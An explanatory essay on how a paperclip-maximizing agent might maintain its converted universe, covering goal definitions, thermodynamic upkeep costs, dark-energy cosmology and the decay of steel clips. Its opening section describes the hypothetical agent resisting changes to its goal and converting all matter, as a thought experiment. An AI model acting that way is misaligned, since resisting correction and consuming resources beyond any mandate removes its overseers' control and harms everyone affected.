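# Maintaining a converted universe: decay, energy and the limits of computation in the far future

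## What is a converted universe, and what would it mean to maintain one?

A converted universe is one in which an agent with a single fixed goal has turned all the matter within its reach into the objects it wants, or into machinery that serves those objects. The idea comes from discussions of artificial intelligence, where writers use it to show how far a capable agent might go in pursuit of a pointless aim. Most of those discussions don't cover what happens after conversion, when radiation and collisions damage the objects, heat shakes their atoms out of place, and, over long enough times, matter itself may decay. Keeping the objects intact might require continued thinking, only a supply of energy, or nothing at all, depending on physics as much as on minds. The problem is related to an older dispute, which Freeman Dyson began and Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman took up, over whether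 thought of any kind can go on forever.

### The paperclip maximizer

The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical agent whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) used it to argue that an artificial mind far more capable than any human need not have human motives. Its sole goal could be "something completely arbitrary", such as manufacturing paperclips, and it would resist any attempt to alter that goal. If programmers gave it this goal by mistake, Bostrom wrote, it would start transforming "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

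The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had used the image a few months earlier, in a March 2003 message to the Extropians mailing list, the earliest confirmed public mention. Bostrom worried that people would specify the wrong goal. According to the AI Alignment Forum's entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant a different failure, in which people give the AI some other goal and its internal processes settle on something that looks random to us, such as tiny molecular squiggles in the shape of a paperclip. How the agent got its goal makes no difference to upkeep, as long as the goal stays fixed.

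The object doesn't have to be a paperclip. The same entry explains that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and nobody has strong feelings about paperclips, as they do about curing cancer. It lists other goals that would end in much the same way, such as maximizing the number of smiles or solving a hard problem in mathematics, for which the agent might turn all available matter into computers. The mathematical goal is a special case because computers working on a problem are already doing something like thinking, while paperclips do nothing. "Paperclip" can therefore stand for any simple object that matters to the agent only by existing in the right shape, and the agent would keep any thinking after the conversion only for its usefulness to the clips.

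### A busy universe or a silent one

People who have considered what would follow conversion disagree about whether any thinking would continue. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun suspects that a world committed to paperclips would be "surprisingly rich". It would need enormous quantities of steel, and so mining, spaceflight and energy on a vast scale, with enough intelligence to coordinate them. Creative thought might even bring play and art. But this mostly describes the building phase, since mining would end when the asteroids ran out. The part of Arun's picture that could outlast construction is something like an immune system. In so large a civilization, some machines would go wrong and begin to serve themselves, and the others would have to keep hunting them down, at least where removing them used fewer resources than tolerating them.

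A more durable argument for a busy universe is that the paperclips need looking after, and that looking after so many objects for so long requires intelligence. The short story *The Last Paperclip*, which tries to make the best case that such a universe would at least be interesting, has a good example. Some of its probes are herders, which stop vast clouds of paperclips from collapsing under their own gravity into planets, stars or black holes, and this work continues after the factories close.

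Others expect thought to dwindle, because the agent values thinking only for the clips it adds. Early on, research into better mining and better factories adds many. Later discoveries add fewer and fewer, until repeating the best known method produces more clips than searching for a better one. When no raw matter remains, even the repetition stops, and the mind itself is material that could be made into paperclips. *The Last Paperclip* ends this way despite its herders. The probes take one another apart until only one remains, which waits a while in case it has missed something and then turns its own body into clips. *Universal Paperclips*, a 2017 browser game by Frank Lantz in which the player acts as the AI, ends similarly. Its final project, according to Universal Paperclips Wiki's *Disassemble Memory* page, is to dismantle the machine's memory for the traces of wire in it.

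One reader of the story objected that natural selection would take over once the probes began to consume each other, because the probes that put survival ahead of paperclips would be the ones left. Another replied that evolution requires copying errors that affect survival, and enough generations for selection to act on them. A swarm may have neither if it checks every copy against the original and its probes need hundreds of millions of years to cross their territory.

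The two camps disagree about whether any work remains after conversion and whether that work requires a mind. The story and the game illustrate this disagreement, but they are not evidence about the far future.

### What the agent is counting

Some of the disagreement goes away once someone states the goal exactly, because "as many paperclips as possible" has at least three readings.

The goal could be to maximise the number of paperclips ever made. An agent with this goal has no reason to maintain its clips, since a clip that rusts away tomorrow still counts towards the total. Taken literally, the goal even favours melting down old clips to make new ones for as long as the fuel lasts. Bostrom's wording fits this reading best, because he refers to manufacturing and manufacturing facilities, but his paper is about motives and does not discuss the question.

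It could also mean the number of clips that exist at a given date. The agent then has reason to maintain its clips until that date, but not afterwards. It might do even better to store its steel in whatever form lasts best and bend it into clips just before that date.

Or it could mean object-years, the number of clips multiplied by the years each one lasts, summed over all time. The *Paperclip maximizer* page on LessWrong, the online forum where much of the discussion has taken place, uses this reading. The page, which Yudkowsky edited, first refers loosely to the greatest number of paperclips existing, then defines the agent's utility as proportional to the number of clips times the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. One clip that lasts two centuries is therefore worth as much as two clips that last one century each, and a second in the most distant future counts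 for as much as a second now.

A small example shows how the readings differ. Suppose an agent has material for 1,000 clips. Under a plan called Spend, it makes all of them at once and never repairs them, and they fall apart after 50 years. Under a plan called Keep, it makes 600 and uses the remaining material for repair machines and fuel. These hold the clips in shape for 200 years and then give out. The table also shows Keep with fuel that lasts only 70 years.

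| Plan | Clips ever made | Clips in year 60 | Object-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend | 1,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Keep, with fuel for 200 years | 600 | 600 | 120,000 |
| Keep, with fuel for 70 years | 600 | 600 | 42,000 |

An agent that counts clips made chooses Spend in every case. With fuel for 200 years, an agent that counts object-years chooses Keep, and so does one that counts the clips in year 60. Cut the fuel to 70 years and those two part company: object-years now favour Spend, while the agent with its eye on year 60 still prefers Keep. (Had its date been year 40, it would have preferred Spend all along.)

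If the agent has material for N clips, gives a share u of it to upkeep, and each clip then lasts L(u) years, the total number of object-years is N × (1 − u) × L(u). Upkeep increases this total when it multiplies the lifetime by more than it divides the number of clips. Keep gives up 40 percent of the clips, so to break even it has to extend their lives by a factor of 1/0.6, from 50 years to a little over 83. If upkeep could go on forever, a single clip would yield infinitely many object-years and so would a billion clips, and the agent could no longer use the totals to choose between them.

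The last probe in the story is right to take itself apart if the goal is to maximize the number of clips ever made. If the goal is to maximize object-years, it should first work out whether it would add more by herding the existing clips so that they last longer or by turning its mass into a handful of new ones. Only counting object-years makes upkeep a task with no fixed end.

### What a paperclip loses

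We need four terms from thermodynamics to describe what upkeep works against, and a steel clip can illustrate all of them. A one-gram clip contains about 10^22 atoms.

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit what an observer can see from outside. In bits, it is the base-2 logarithm of that number. A perfect clip has an atom at every site in the metal. If a stray particle knocks one atom out, the clip looks the same, but the hole could be at any of 10^22 sites, so the clip's entropy rises by log2(10^22), or about 73 bits. Far more arrangements of the atoms make a damaged clip than a perfect one, and still more make dust, so random knocks tend to damage the clip and almost never repair it.

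Putting an atom back lowers the clip's entropy. The second law of thermodynamics allows that only if entropy rises by at least as much somewhere else, and arranging this takes free energy, the part of a system's energy that can still do work. If the clip is heated in a flame and carried into a cool room, it could drive a very small engine while it is hotter than the room. Once it has cooled, the energy still exists in the air and the walls, but it can no longer drive anything. The room acts as a heat bath, a body so large that it absorbs the clip's heat without any noticeable change in its own temperature. For a clip adrift between galaxies, the heat bath is the faint radiation that fills space.

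Negentropy is the gap between a system's entropy and the most it could have at the same energy. Picture a clip that exchanges nothing with its surroundings, one half at 400 kelvin and the other at 300. Heat flows across until the whole clip is at 350. The energy is exactly what it was, but the entropy has risen by roughly 5 × 10^20 bits, and that amount was the negentropy in the uneven temperature. An engine between the hot half and the cold half could have spent some of it on repairs. With the clip evenly warm, the chance has gone. People speak of a dying universe running out of energy, but energy is conserved, and what repair uses up is negentropy. (Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum amount of heat for each bit erased, gives the rate of exchange.)

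### Four kinds of maintenance

Some clips may not need a steady supply of work. *Minimum energetic cost to maintain a target nonequilibrium state* (Horowitz, Zhou and England, 2017) calculates the least power needed to hold a system in a state it would otherwise drift out of. Its examples come from living cells, but the mathematics applies to any system that hops at random among a set of states while in contact with a heat bath. Left alone, such a system relaxes to thermal equilibrium. If someone can change the energies of the states so that the wanted state is the equilibrium, the change takes work once, and the state then persists without further work. If the energies are fixed, something has to keep doing work to push the system back for as long as the state is maintained.

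The power needed to maintain an object depends on how sturdy it is and how strict the standard is. Suppose the object may be out of its proper state for only a small fraction ε of the time, and that random disturbances knock it out of that state once every τ seconds on average. The minimum power then scales as (kT/τ) × ln(1/ε), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Tightening the standard from one part in a thousand to one part in a million only doubles the minimum power. Making the object ten times sturdier, so that τ is ten times longer, cuts it to a tenth. The calculation assumes that the disturbances come from heat, so it doesn't cover damage from cosmic rays, which strike with far more energy.

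"Maintenance" can therefore mean different things that are easy to confuse. The least demanding is durability, which needs no action once the object exists. The agent makes its clips thick, leaves them cold and far apart, and does nothing more. A bent wire is not in true equilibrium, since a round bead of the same steel has less surface area and so less energy, but the wire may take an extremely long time to turn into a bead.

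The next kind of maintenance is repair by a fixed rule, which uses up free energy but involves no learning, planning or model of the world. Cells do this when molecules called chaperones burn chemical fuel to stop proteins from clumping together, and computers do it when they correct errors in stored data. In the online discussion *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, one participant expected the agent's goals to mutate over the eons. Others answered that properly stored data need not drift, because backups and checksums catch errors with little computation, and every hard drive already sets aside part of its space for error correction. That answer applies to data, but maintaining a paperclip also requires tools, which wear out.

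Adaptive control goes further by adjusting the procedure to conditions. For example, a herder might measure how fast its cloud of clips is contracting, update its forecast and change its thrust to match. Its designer could still have decided in advance what it measures and how it can respond. Open-ended thought means going beyond such preset options by noticing kinds of damage that nobody foresaw, working out the physics behind them and inventing a remedy. This is what people have in mind when they imagine a converted universe full of science.

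Each step up from durability needs its own argument. Clips decay, so durability will not last forever, but the repairer may not have to learn anything. Repair uses free energy for as long as it continues, but it may not require thought. The minimum energy use that Horowitz and colleagues derived depends on temperature, the rate of damage and the standard of accuracy, and it contains no term for intelligence. Adaptive control is necessary only if hazards vary in ways no fixed procedure could handle, and open-ended thought only if the hazards go on being new for as long as the clips last. The agent might have other reasons to keep a mind running, such as the chance of meeting a rival, but those are strategic. The physical question is which of the four kinds of maintenance the clips require, and for how long.

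## In what kind of future would the objects have to last?

How long the clips could last depends first on the future of the universe, and so on dark energy. Dark energy is unidentified, makes up about 70 percent of the universe's energy and speeds up its expansion. Most cosmologists still start from the simplest assumption, that its density is the same everywhere and at all times, in which case the universe expands forever. Evidence against that assumption has built up since 2024, and a few of the alternatives would end everything within tens of billions of years.

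### The timetable

Adams and Laughlin worked out most of the dates for endless expansion in *A Dying Universe* (1996), two years before astronomers discovered that the expansion was accelerating. The dates that depend on the acceleration come from *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017).

| Years from now | Event |
|---|---|
| 10^11 | Groups of galaxies lose all contact with one another |
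| 1.4 × 10^12 | The radiation left over from the Big Bang reaches its lowest temperature |
| 10^12 to 10^13 | Galaxies run out of gas for new stars |
| 10^14 | The last ordinary stars go out |
| 10^19 | Most stars have left their galaxies |
| 10^30 to 10^40 | Protons decay, if they decay at all |
| 10^60 to 10^100 | Black holes evaporate |

Stars last this long because the small ones burn slowly. A star with a tenth of the Sun's mass lives for about 10^13 years, a thousand times as long as the Sun, and about 80 percent of stars that ever formed have barely begun to age. Galaxies break up because stars that pass close to each other change each other's speed. Most stars eventually move fast enough to escape, and a minority end in the black hole at the centre. The timing is very uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues give 10^19 years in one passage and 10^16 in another, while Adams and Laughlin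 allow anything from 10^15 to 10^25.

A paperclip maximizer would change this timetable, because stars are raw material and a converted universe might have none left to go out. It might not hurry, though. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star radiates away less than a thousandth of its mass over its lifetime. An agent that can turn matter entirely into energy loses little by letting stars burn, but one that can only fuse hydrogen loses much of its fuel. The isolation of the galaxies and the cooling of the sky would still constrain the agent, because any local change to the dark energy driving the expansion, if one is possible at all, would spread no faster than light.

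### The horizon

If dark energy is constant, space eventually grows by the same fraction in every equal stretch of time. A distant object then recedes at a speed v = Hd, where d is its distance and H is the expansion rate. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, put the long-run value of H at about 59 kilometres per second for every megaparsec (3.26 million light-years). The recession speed reaches the speed of light at about 17 billion light-years. This distance is the horizon, and no signal sent from beyond it will ever arrive. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, got 18 billion light-years from older data.

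The galaxies now crossing the horizon are those whose light reaches us stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength (Davis 2026, *The Expanding Universe*). We will keep receiving light they emitted billions of years ago, but we will never see them as they are today, and a probe launched today would never reach them.

The horizon therefore limits the number of clips. According to Sandberg and colleagues, probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10^50 kilograms of matter, and probes at 99 percent about 2 × 10^52. About 85 percent of that is dark matter, which nobody knows how to make into clips. Planets and other solid bodies within reach of the faster probes have a total mass of 2.7 × 10^47 kilograms, enough for 2.7 × 10^50 one-gram clips if all of it could become steel. The stars hold 700 times as much mass, but mostly as hydrogen and helium, which the agent would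 have to fuse into iron.

Most of this matter will not stay together. Gravity holds individual groups and clusters of galaxies together against the expansion, but the space between them keeps growing, and in 100 to 120 billion years each will be alone inside its own horizon. An agent that only wants its clips to exist loses nothing by this, since clips in places it can never hear from again count just as much. But each group or cluster will have to maintain its clips with its own fuel, tools and copy of the instructions, and a fix discovered in one can never reach the others.

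The agent might be able to bring distant matter home before cosmic expansion carries it out of reach. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a cluster might gather about 2,700 times its own mass, but the journeys would use up more than nine tenths of all the matter within reach. The calculation assumes that dark matter and thin gas can serve as propellant. If they can't, the yield falls by at least a factor of a hundred.

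### The coldest temperature

A horizon also has a temperature. Black holes glow faintly because their horizons cut outside observers off from part of the quantum fields that fill space, and the cosmic horizon has a similar effect on everyone inside it. Its temperature is T = ħH/2πk, where H is the expansion rate, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and k is Boltzmann's constant. Sandberg and colleagues give about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin, and the long-run expansion rate from Lahav and Shah gives a slightly lower value of 2.3 × 10^-30 kelvin. Physicists call this the de Sitter temperature, after the astronomer who first described a universe of this kind.

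The background radiation left over from the Big Bang is now at 2.7 kelvin. Once dark energy dominates completely, its temperature will fall tenfold every 38 billion years or so. After about thirty such drops, which will take a little over a trillion years (Sandberg and colleagues say 1.4 trillion), radiation from the cosmic horizon will keep the temperature of empty space from falling further. This minimum temperature sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and so limits all future computation.

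The cold will arrive long before the last stars go out. Small stars will still be shining when the universe is a hundred times older, and their light, together with heat from any decaying matter and evaporating black holes, will keep much of the sky above the minimum temperature. The heat bath will be at 10^-30 kelvin only once every other source has faded. A clip near a working star would be far warmer.

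Horizon radiation never fades, but it can't serve as fuel. An object at the horizon's temperature can't drive an engine, just as an object that has cooled to room temperature can't drive one in that room. Getting work out of the radiation would require something colder, and cooling a body below the horizon's temperature takes more free energy than the engine could return. Krauss and Starkman add that horizon radiation, unlike ordinary light, has the energy and pressure of the vacuum itself. Extracting work from it would therefore require tapping the vacuum energy, which is impossible while dark energy stays constant.

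Large black holes are an exception for a while, because their horizons are much colder than today's sky and could absorb waste heat. A black hole of a billion solar masses stays colder than the sky for roughly 520 billion years. After that, it gives off more heat than it takes in.

### What heat death means

People often call the end of this timetable heat death. Ćirković's *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* traces the idea to Hermann Helmholtz in 1854 and defines it as a state of maximum entropy. In that state negentropy is zero, so nothing can drive a repair.

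Heat death is the state of maximum entropy. Low temperature alone is not enough, since the background reaches its lowest temperature while stars are still burning. A clip has less entropy than the dust it could become, so heat death would be complete only after every process that damages the clips had ended. For upkeep, the date on which an island runs out of usable fuel matters more. It comes earlier, and after it the island can no longer maintain its clips, which then last only as long as their own durability allows.

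### Is dark energy constant?

Cosmologists describe dark energy by the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, written w, which is exactly −1 if dark energy is constant. The strongest evidence that w changes comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a galaxy survey on a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left a preferred spacing between galaxies, and DESI uses this spacing as a ruler to measure how fast space has expanded at different times. The distances it measures are about 2 percent shorter than the standard model predicts from the background radiation, while exploding stars in the nearby universe look about 2 percent too far away.

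In 2025 the DESI team combined data on 14 million galaxies, the background radiation and a sample of supernovae, and found a 4.2σ preference for dark energy that changes over time. If dark energy were constant, chance alone would produce a mismatch this large about once in 37,000 tries. Lahav and Shah report that better calibration of the supernovae has since reduced the preference to between 3.2σ and 3.4σ, or roughly one in 700 to one in 1,500. Physicists usually wait for 5σ before claiming a discovery. By a different statistical method, 3.2σ corresponds to odds of only about five to one in favour of changing dark energy.

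The strength of the evidence that dark energy changes depends heavily on the choice of data. Forero-Sánchez, Novell-Masot and colleagues (2026), in *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO*, added information on how galaxies cluster in threes and found that DESI alone was within 1σ of constant dark energy. The preference for change was 1.6σ when they added supernovae, 2.8σ when they added the background radiation instead, and 3.1σ when they added both. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy*, tried five formulas for how w might change, each with three supernova samples, and got results from 2.1σ to 3.7σ. With data from the South Pole Telescope, *SPT-3G D1* (2026) finds less than 3σ for two of three supernova samples. *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear* (2026), which analyses how gravity distorts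 the images of distant galaxies, also favours change, but it includes the DESI and supernova data, so it is not an independent check.

So the signal comes mainly from disagreement between data sets that constant dark energy can fit one at a time. A hidden error in one of them could produce it. One possible source is the optical depth, a measure of how much the gas around the first stars scattered the background radiation. Planck satellite data put it between about 0.05 and 0.06, and a value above 0.07 would make constant dark energy the better fit again. However, constant dark energy now requires the three kinds of neutrino to have a combined mass below 0.048 electronvolts, while laboratory experiments imply at least 0.058. Lahav and Shah's verdict is "Not Proven", which seems fair. DESI's next public data release is due in spring 2027, and the supernovae that the Rubin Observatory is expected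 to find could settle the question a few years later.

### If dark energy fades

Lahav and Shah extend a typical fit into the future and find that, if the signal is real, the universe still expands forever. Dark energy fades, matter dominates again in about 6 billion years, and the expansion slows towards zero. Such a universe would have no permanent horizon and no lowest temperature, so it would be much closer to the one in which Dyson thought life could continue indefinitely.

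Relying on this would be rash. The usual formula, w = w0 + wa(1 − a), where a is the size of the universe relative to today, is a convenient summary of the past. With w0 = −0.75 and wa = −0.85, it gives a w of nearly 7 by the time the universe is ten times its present size. Ordinary matter has a w of about 0 and radiation has 1/3, so the formula must fail well before then. The data can show that dark energy has changed without establishing how it will behave over the next trillion years.

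Without a permanent horizon, more and more matter would come into the agent's view, but Krauss and Starkman argue that no one could collect more than a finite amount of it. In a universe dominated by matter, density falls as the inverse square of time. To collect an unlimited total, each kilogram of collecting machinery would have to sweep a yearly volume that grows at least in proportion to time. Machines that grab nearby matter have a fixed reach, so they can't do this. Gravity reaches further, but the even spread of matter around a heavy body limits how much it can pull in. The exception is a universe where ever larger structures keep forming, but those structures eventually collapse into black holes, presumably with the clips inside.

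### If the end comes early

Fading dark energy is usually not enough to make the universe recollapse. In models based on DESI's results, the density of dark energy becomes negative, and it then pulls space together. Ngo (2026), in *Principle of no paradoxical Universe*, gives an example in which dark energy is a field that behaves like a ball near the top of a hill. The expansion of space acted as friction and held the ball still for billions of years. It has recently begun to roll, and the field's energy will eventually fall below zero. With the values that best fit the data, the universe lasts about 35 billion years in total, of which about 21 billion remain.

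That figure depends on a part of the hill nobody has observed. The measurements cover the gentle slope near the top, and the drop below zero comes from the formula Ngo chose as a proof of concept. Lahav and Shah mention two other kinds of recollapse, one with a negative cosmological constant and one in which space is closed and dark energy decays, but the data don't favor either. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls a collapse a "remote possibility", and the 2026 results give no reason to think it more likely than that.

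A collapsing universe heats up because the background radiation grows hotter as space shrinks. Steel melts at about 1,800 kelvin, which the radiation would reach when the universe was around 1/660 of its present size, probably within the last million years of the collapse. Until then, the clips would need only the kind of upkeep they need now.

Vacuum decay would be more abrupt. Empty space may not be in its state of lowest energy. If it isn't, a small region could tunnel into a lower state at any time, and the change would spread at nearly the speed of light, altering the properties of particles. It would arrive without warning and could not be repaired. Calculations from the measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest a wait vastly longer than the present age of the universe, but they are uncertain by many powers of ten and assume that no unknown particles affect the result.

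Damage doesn't matter if it takes longer than the universe is likely to last. If the universe collapsed in 21 billion years, the agent could ignore the isolation of the galaxies, the minimum temperature, the break-up of galaxies, the decay of protons and the evaporation of every known black hole, since even the lightest would take roughly 10^67 years to evaporate. It would not run short of starlight either, because the smallest stars would still be burning at the collapse. The agent would still have to consider quicker kinds of damage, such as corrosion, collisions, cosmic rays and the slow gathering of loose clips under their own gravity. If a plain steel clip could survive those for 21 billion years, any material used for upkeep would be wasted.

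An agent that counts object-years has reason to plan for the long future even if it thinks that future is unlikely. Suppose it assigns a 99 percent chance to a collapse in 21 billion years and a 1 percent chance to a universe in which its clips could last 10^19 years. The unlikely future contributes about 10^17 expected years per clip, nearly five million times as many as the likely one. Slow decay therefore remains the agent's main problem, unless preparing for it would mean having far fewer clips early on.

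## What would knock the objects out of shape, and how fast?

Most things that can damage a steel paperclip in space, such as heat, radiation, dust and gravity, move its atoms to the wrong places without destroying them. A machine with enough free energy could put them back. (The loss of matter itself is a separate problem.) The agent can prevent several of these processes with almost no effort by keeping the clips cold or far apart. Others continue whatever the agent does, but so slowly that an ordinary clip might outlast the stars.

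### Heat

An atom in a solid vibrates about 10^13 times a second, held in place by its neighbours. To reach another site it has to get over an energy barrier, and each vibration is an attempt. The chance that heat supplies enough energy on any one attempt is e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier and T is the temperature. The average wait is therefore

t = 10^-13 seconds × e^(E/kT)

With a barrier of one electronvolt, the energy an electron gains from a one-volt battery, E/kT is about 39 at 300 kelvin, and the atom moves roughly once in two hours. At 30 kelvin, E/kT is 387. Because the wait grows exponentially with E/kT, it rises to about 10^147 years.

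Atoms deep inside iron are harder to move than this, since they can jump only when a neighbouring site is empty. Opening a gap and jumping into it takes between 2.5 and 3 electronvolts in total, so even at room temperature an atom would move less than once in 10^20 years. Atoms on the surface have fewer neighbours holding them, so their barrier is closer to one electronvolt. They would move first, rounding off a clip's edges. Evaporation is slower, because an iron atom needs about 4.3 electronvolts to leave the surface, which would take around 10^51 years at 300 kelvin.

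De Vries, Schellenberg and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Gigayear Storage Using a Silicon-Nitride/Tungsten Based Medium*, used the same formula when they set out to build an archive that would last between a million and a billion years. They assumed 10^9 attempts a second and allowed one bit in 100,000 to go wrong, which error-correcting codes can handle. The data then lasts a million years with a barrier of 63 kT. Raising the barrier by one ninth, to 70 kT (about 1.8 electronvolts at room temperature), makes it last a thousand times longer, or a billion years.

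De Vries and colleagues made their test medium from tungsten lines less than 100 nanometres wide, sealed in silicon nitride. They baked it at 473 kelvin for an hour and saw no damage. By their formula, an hour without damage at 461 kelvin is enough to show a life of a million years at room temperature. In other samples, barcodes became harder to read after heating because the coating cracked, and four hours at 1,373 kelvin destroyed the lines completely. The extrapolation also assumes that a single barrier protects each bit, but a real material may fail in a series of smaller steps. An oven can only test for heat damage, and they list other dangers, including meteor impact and theft.

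Heat is the easiest problem to solve for the clips. A clip far from any star will cool on its own to within a few degrees of absolute zero. Only clips near a warm machine or a star that is still shining need shade.

### Cosmic rays

Cold does not protect objects from cosmic rays, which are atomic nuclei, mostly of hydrogen and helium, travelling at close to the speed of light. A typical one carries about a billion electronvolts, and knocking an iron atom out of its site takes about 40. The displaced atom leaves a hole, called a vacancy, and lodges in a gap between other atoms. *Beam-Material Interaction* (2016) calls such displacement the dominant mechanism of structural damage in inorganic materials. An atom that is hit hard enough displaces others, so one cosmic ray can displace hundreds. Engineers measure the total in displacements per atom. A dose of one means that each atom has been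 displaced once on average.

Hippke, Leyland and Learned (2017), in *Interstellar communication. VII. Benchmarking inscribed matter probes*, estimated how quickly particles displace atoms in a small probe carrying a message between stars. About 11 particles cross each square centimetre every second. Roughly a tenth of them hit something inside a probe a centimetre across, and each hit displaces fewer than 1,000 atoms. Fewer than 10^11 of the 10^23 atoms in a cubic centimetre are therefore displaced each year, so an average atom would stay in place for at least a trillion years.

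Laboratory measurements give a similar figure. In *Calculation of displacement damage cross-section for charged particles*, Yin, Konobeyev and colleagues collected results from experimenters who fired protons into metals and inferred the number of displaced atoms from the rise in electrical resistance. The results are expressed as a cross-section, the effective target area of each atom. For iron, it is 925 to 1,090 barns (a barn is 10^-24 square centimetres), give or take 25%, at proton energies of 0.4 to 3 billion electronvolts. Multiplying by the flux that Hippke and colleagues used gives about 3 × 10^-13 displacements per atom per year, or one per atom every 3 trillion years. A one-gram clip with 10^22 atoms would still have about a hundred atoms displaced every second.

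The choice of metal changes the rate by a factor of a few at most. Yin and colleagues list only one direct measurement for aluminium, 333 barns at a lower energy, while tungsten ranges from about 1,600 to 4,100 barns.

Metal can take heavy radiation damage and keep its shape. *Activation and radiation damage in the environment of hadron accelerators* (2013) describes tungsten rods at Los Alamos that spent up to six months in a proton beam and received 23 displacements per atom. They became harder and less ductile, and they cracked lengthwise when researchers compressed them by about 20 percent, but they were still rods. Iron in interstellar space would need about 70 trillion years to receive the same dose at today's flux. A clip that never holds paper would not be bent in use, so brittleness would matter only if something hit it.

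The comparison is imperfect because the rods were at 50 to 270 °C, warm enough for some displaced atoms to move back into vacancies. More of the damage would remain in a clip at a few kelvin, even though the cold prevents another kind of fault. An agent might do well to warm its clips briefly every trillion years or so.

Shielding works but takes a lot of material. Hippke and colleagues cite an experiment in which 3 centimetres of polyethylene stopped only 10 percent of such particles, and 10 centimetres stopped 30 percent. Stopping nearly all of them would take several metres. For a probe, they recommend using the mass for spare copies of the data instead. An agent with a great many clips could use less extra material by piling them up so that the outer ones protect the rest.

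### When the supernovae stop

Today's cosmic-ray flux won't last. Most cosmic rays in the Galaxy probably get their energy from supernovae, the explosions of massive stars, and slowly leak into intergalactic space. *GALPROP cosmic-ray propagation code* (2017) reports that Voyager 1 has measured a steady flux since August 2012, when it moved beyond the Sun's influence. The flux is steady only because new supernovae replace the particles that leak out.

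Physicists use beryllium-10 to estimate how quickly cosmic rays leave the Galaxy. Cosmic rays produce it when they break up heavier nuclei, and it decays in about 1.4 million years, so the amount that remains indicates how long the particles have been travelling. *The origin of Galactic cosmic rays* (2019) gives an escape time of 10 to 20 million years. Lipari (2014), in *The lifetime of cosmic rays in the Milky Way*, argues that the usual figure of 15 million years comes from too simple a model, and that a more realistic model gives a figure two to four times longer. Even if the escape time is 60 million years, the flux would fall to less than a ten-millionth of its present level within a billion years of the last supernova.

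Stars massive enough to explode in this way live for only millions of years, so their supernovae will end soon after star formation does, by about 10^13 years from now. After that, Adams and Laughlin expect explosions only when two dead stars called white dwarfs collide and their combined mass is too great to support itself, which they estimate will happen at most once per galaxy every 10^12 years. The Milky Way now has about two supernovae a century, so the average flux would be about twenty billion times lower than today's. Over the 10^19 years or so that galaxies last, this flux would displace fewer than one iron atom in a thousand.

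Nearly all the damage therefore comes early. If the cosmic-ray flux stayed at today's level for 10^13 years, iron would receive about three displacements per atom, and the real dose should be smaller because star formation is already declining. The tungsten rods kept their shape through 23 displacements per atom. On these figures, cosmic rays alone would probably never destroy a one-gram clip. The agent could reduce the dose further by dismantling massive stars before they explode, though its own reactors and jets from large black holes would still produce some radiation.

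### Gas and dust

Estimates of erosion differ by a factor of millions. *The Interstellar Interlopers* (2022), a review of comets and asteroids from other stars, says that impacts by interstellar dust remove about 0.1 metres of a comet's surface every billion years. A wire one millimetre thick, worn down from all sides at that rate, would be gone in 5 million years. Hippke and colleagues cite a rate of 22 micrometres per million years for iron meteorites in the solar system, and put the rate in interstellar space a million times lower. At that lower rate, the same wire would last for more than 20 trillion years. Comets are mostly ice, but the difference between ice and iron can't plausibly account for the whole gap.

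The records on the two Voyager spacecraft are a useful check because they are real metal objects on known paths. Each is a gold-plated copper disc with sounds and images cut into it. TheSpaceWriter's *Messaging the Cosmos* (2021) describes a conference paper by Nick Oberg on whether the discs would survive their journey through the Galaxy's clouds. A 2020 paper quoted by IFLScience estimates that after 5 billion years, the outward face of Voyager 1's record is about 99 percent likely to be unreadable, compared with about 20 percent for Voyager 2's. The inward faces will probably survive, since the spacecraft shields them.

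A groove is much harder to keep readable than a shape is to keep recognizable, because erosion can remove the message from a disc and leave the disc itself. A clip only has to keep its shape, so one a millimetre thick should last for billions of years in the Galaxy as it is now. It is unclear whether it would last for trillions.

Hot gas wears objects away more evenly, because fast ions knock atoms off the surface one at a time. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) adopts an erosion rate of 0.01 micrometres per million years for gas above a million kelvin with one particle in every 100 cubic centimetres. At that rate, a dust grain one micrometre in radius would disappear in 100 million years, and a wire half a millimetre in radius in 50 billion. The paper's estimate of a grain's overall lifetime is longer, from several hundred million years to more than a billion, because grains spend little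 of their time in such gas.

All these rates describe space as it is now. A paperclip maximizer would have collected what gas and dust it could as raw material, so most of the remaining dust might be fragments of broken clips. Clips could also be stored outside the galaxies, where there is far less to run into. According to the Voyager paper, the spacecraft would likewise have less to run into if the merger with the Andromeda galaxy, in about 5 billion years, throws them out.

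### Impurities in the metal

Some damage starts inside the clip, because steel contains traces of uranium. Half of any uranium-238 decays every 4.5 billion years. Each decaying nucleus passes through a chain of other elements before becoming lead, and emits eight alpha particles, which are fast helium nuclei. Each emission leaves about a thousand atoms out of place, mostly because the heavy nucleus recoils.

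The total damage is small because the uranium runs out. With one uranium atom per billion atoms of steel, the whole decay chain would cause about 10^-5 displacements per atom, as much as cosmic rays now cause in 30 million years. Shielding and cold make no difference, since the uranium is inside the metal and nuclear decay does not depend on temperature. The agent could refine its steel more carefully or accept the damage.

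### Contact, collisions and collapse

Two clean pieces of the same metal can join when they touch, which engineers call cold welding. On Earth, a thin film of oxide prevents this and grows back after every scratch. In a vacuum the film doesn't grow back, and where bare iron touches bare iron, the atoms bond as they would inside a single piece. This needs no heat, so a pile of rubbing clips could slowly become one porous lump. A durable coating or keeping the clips apart would prevent it.

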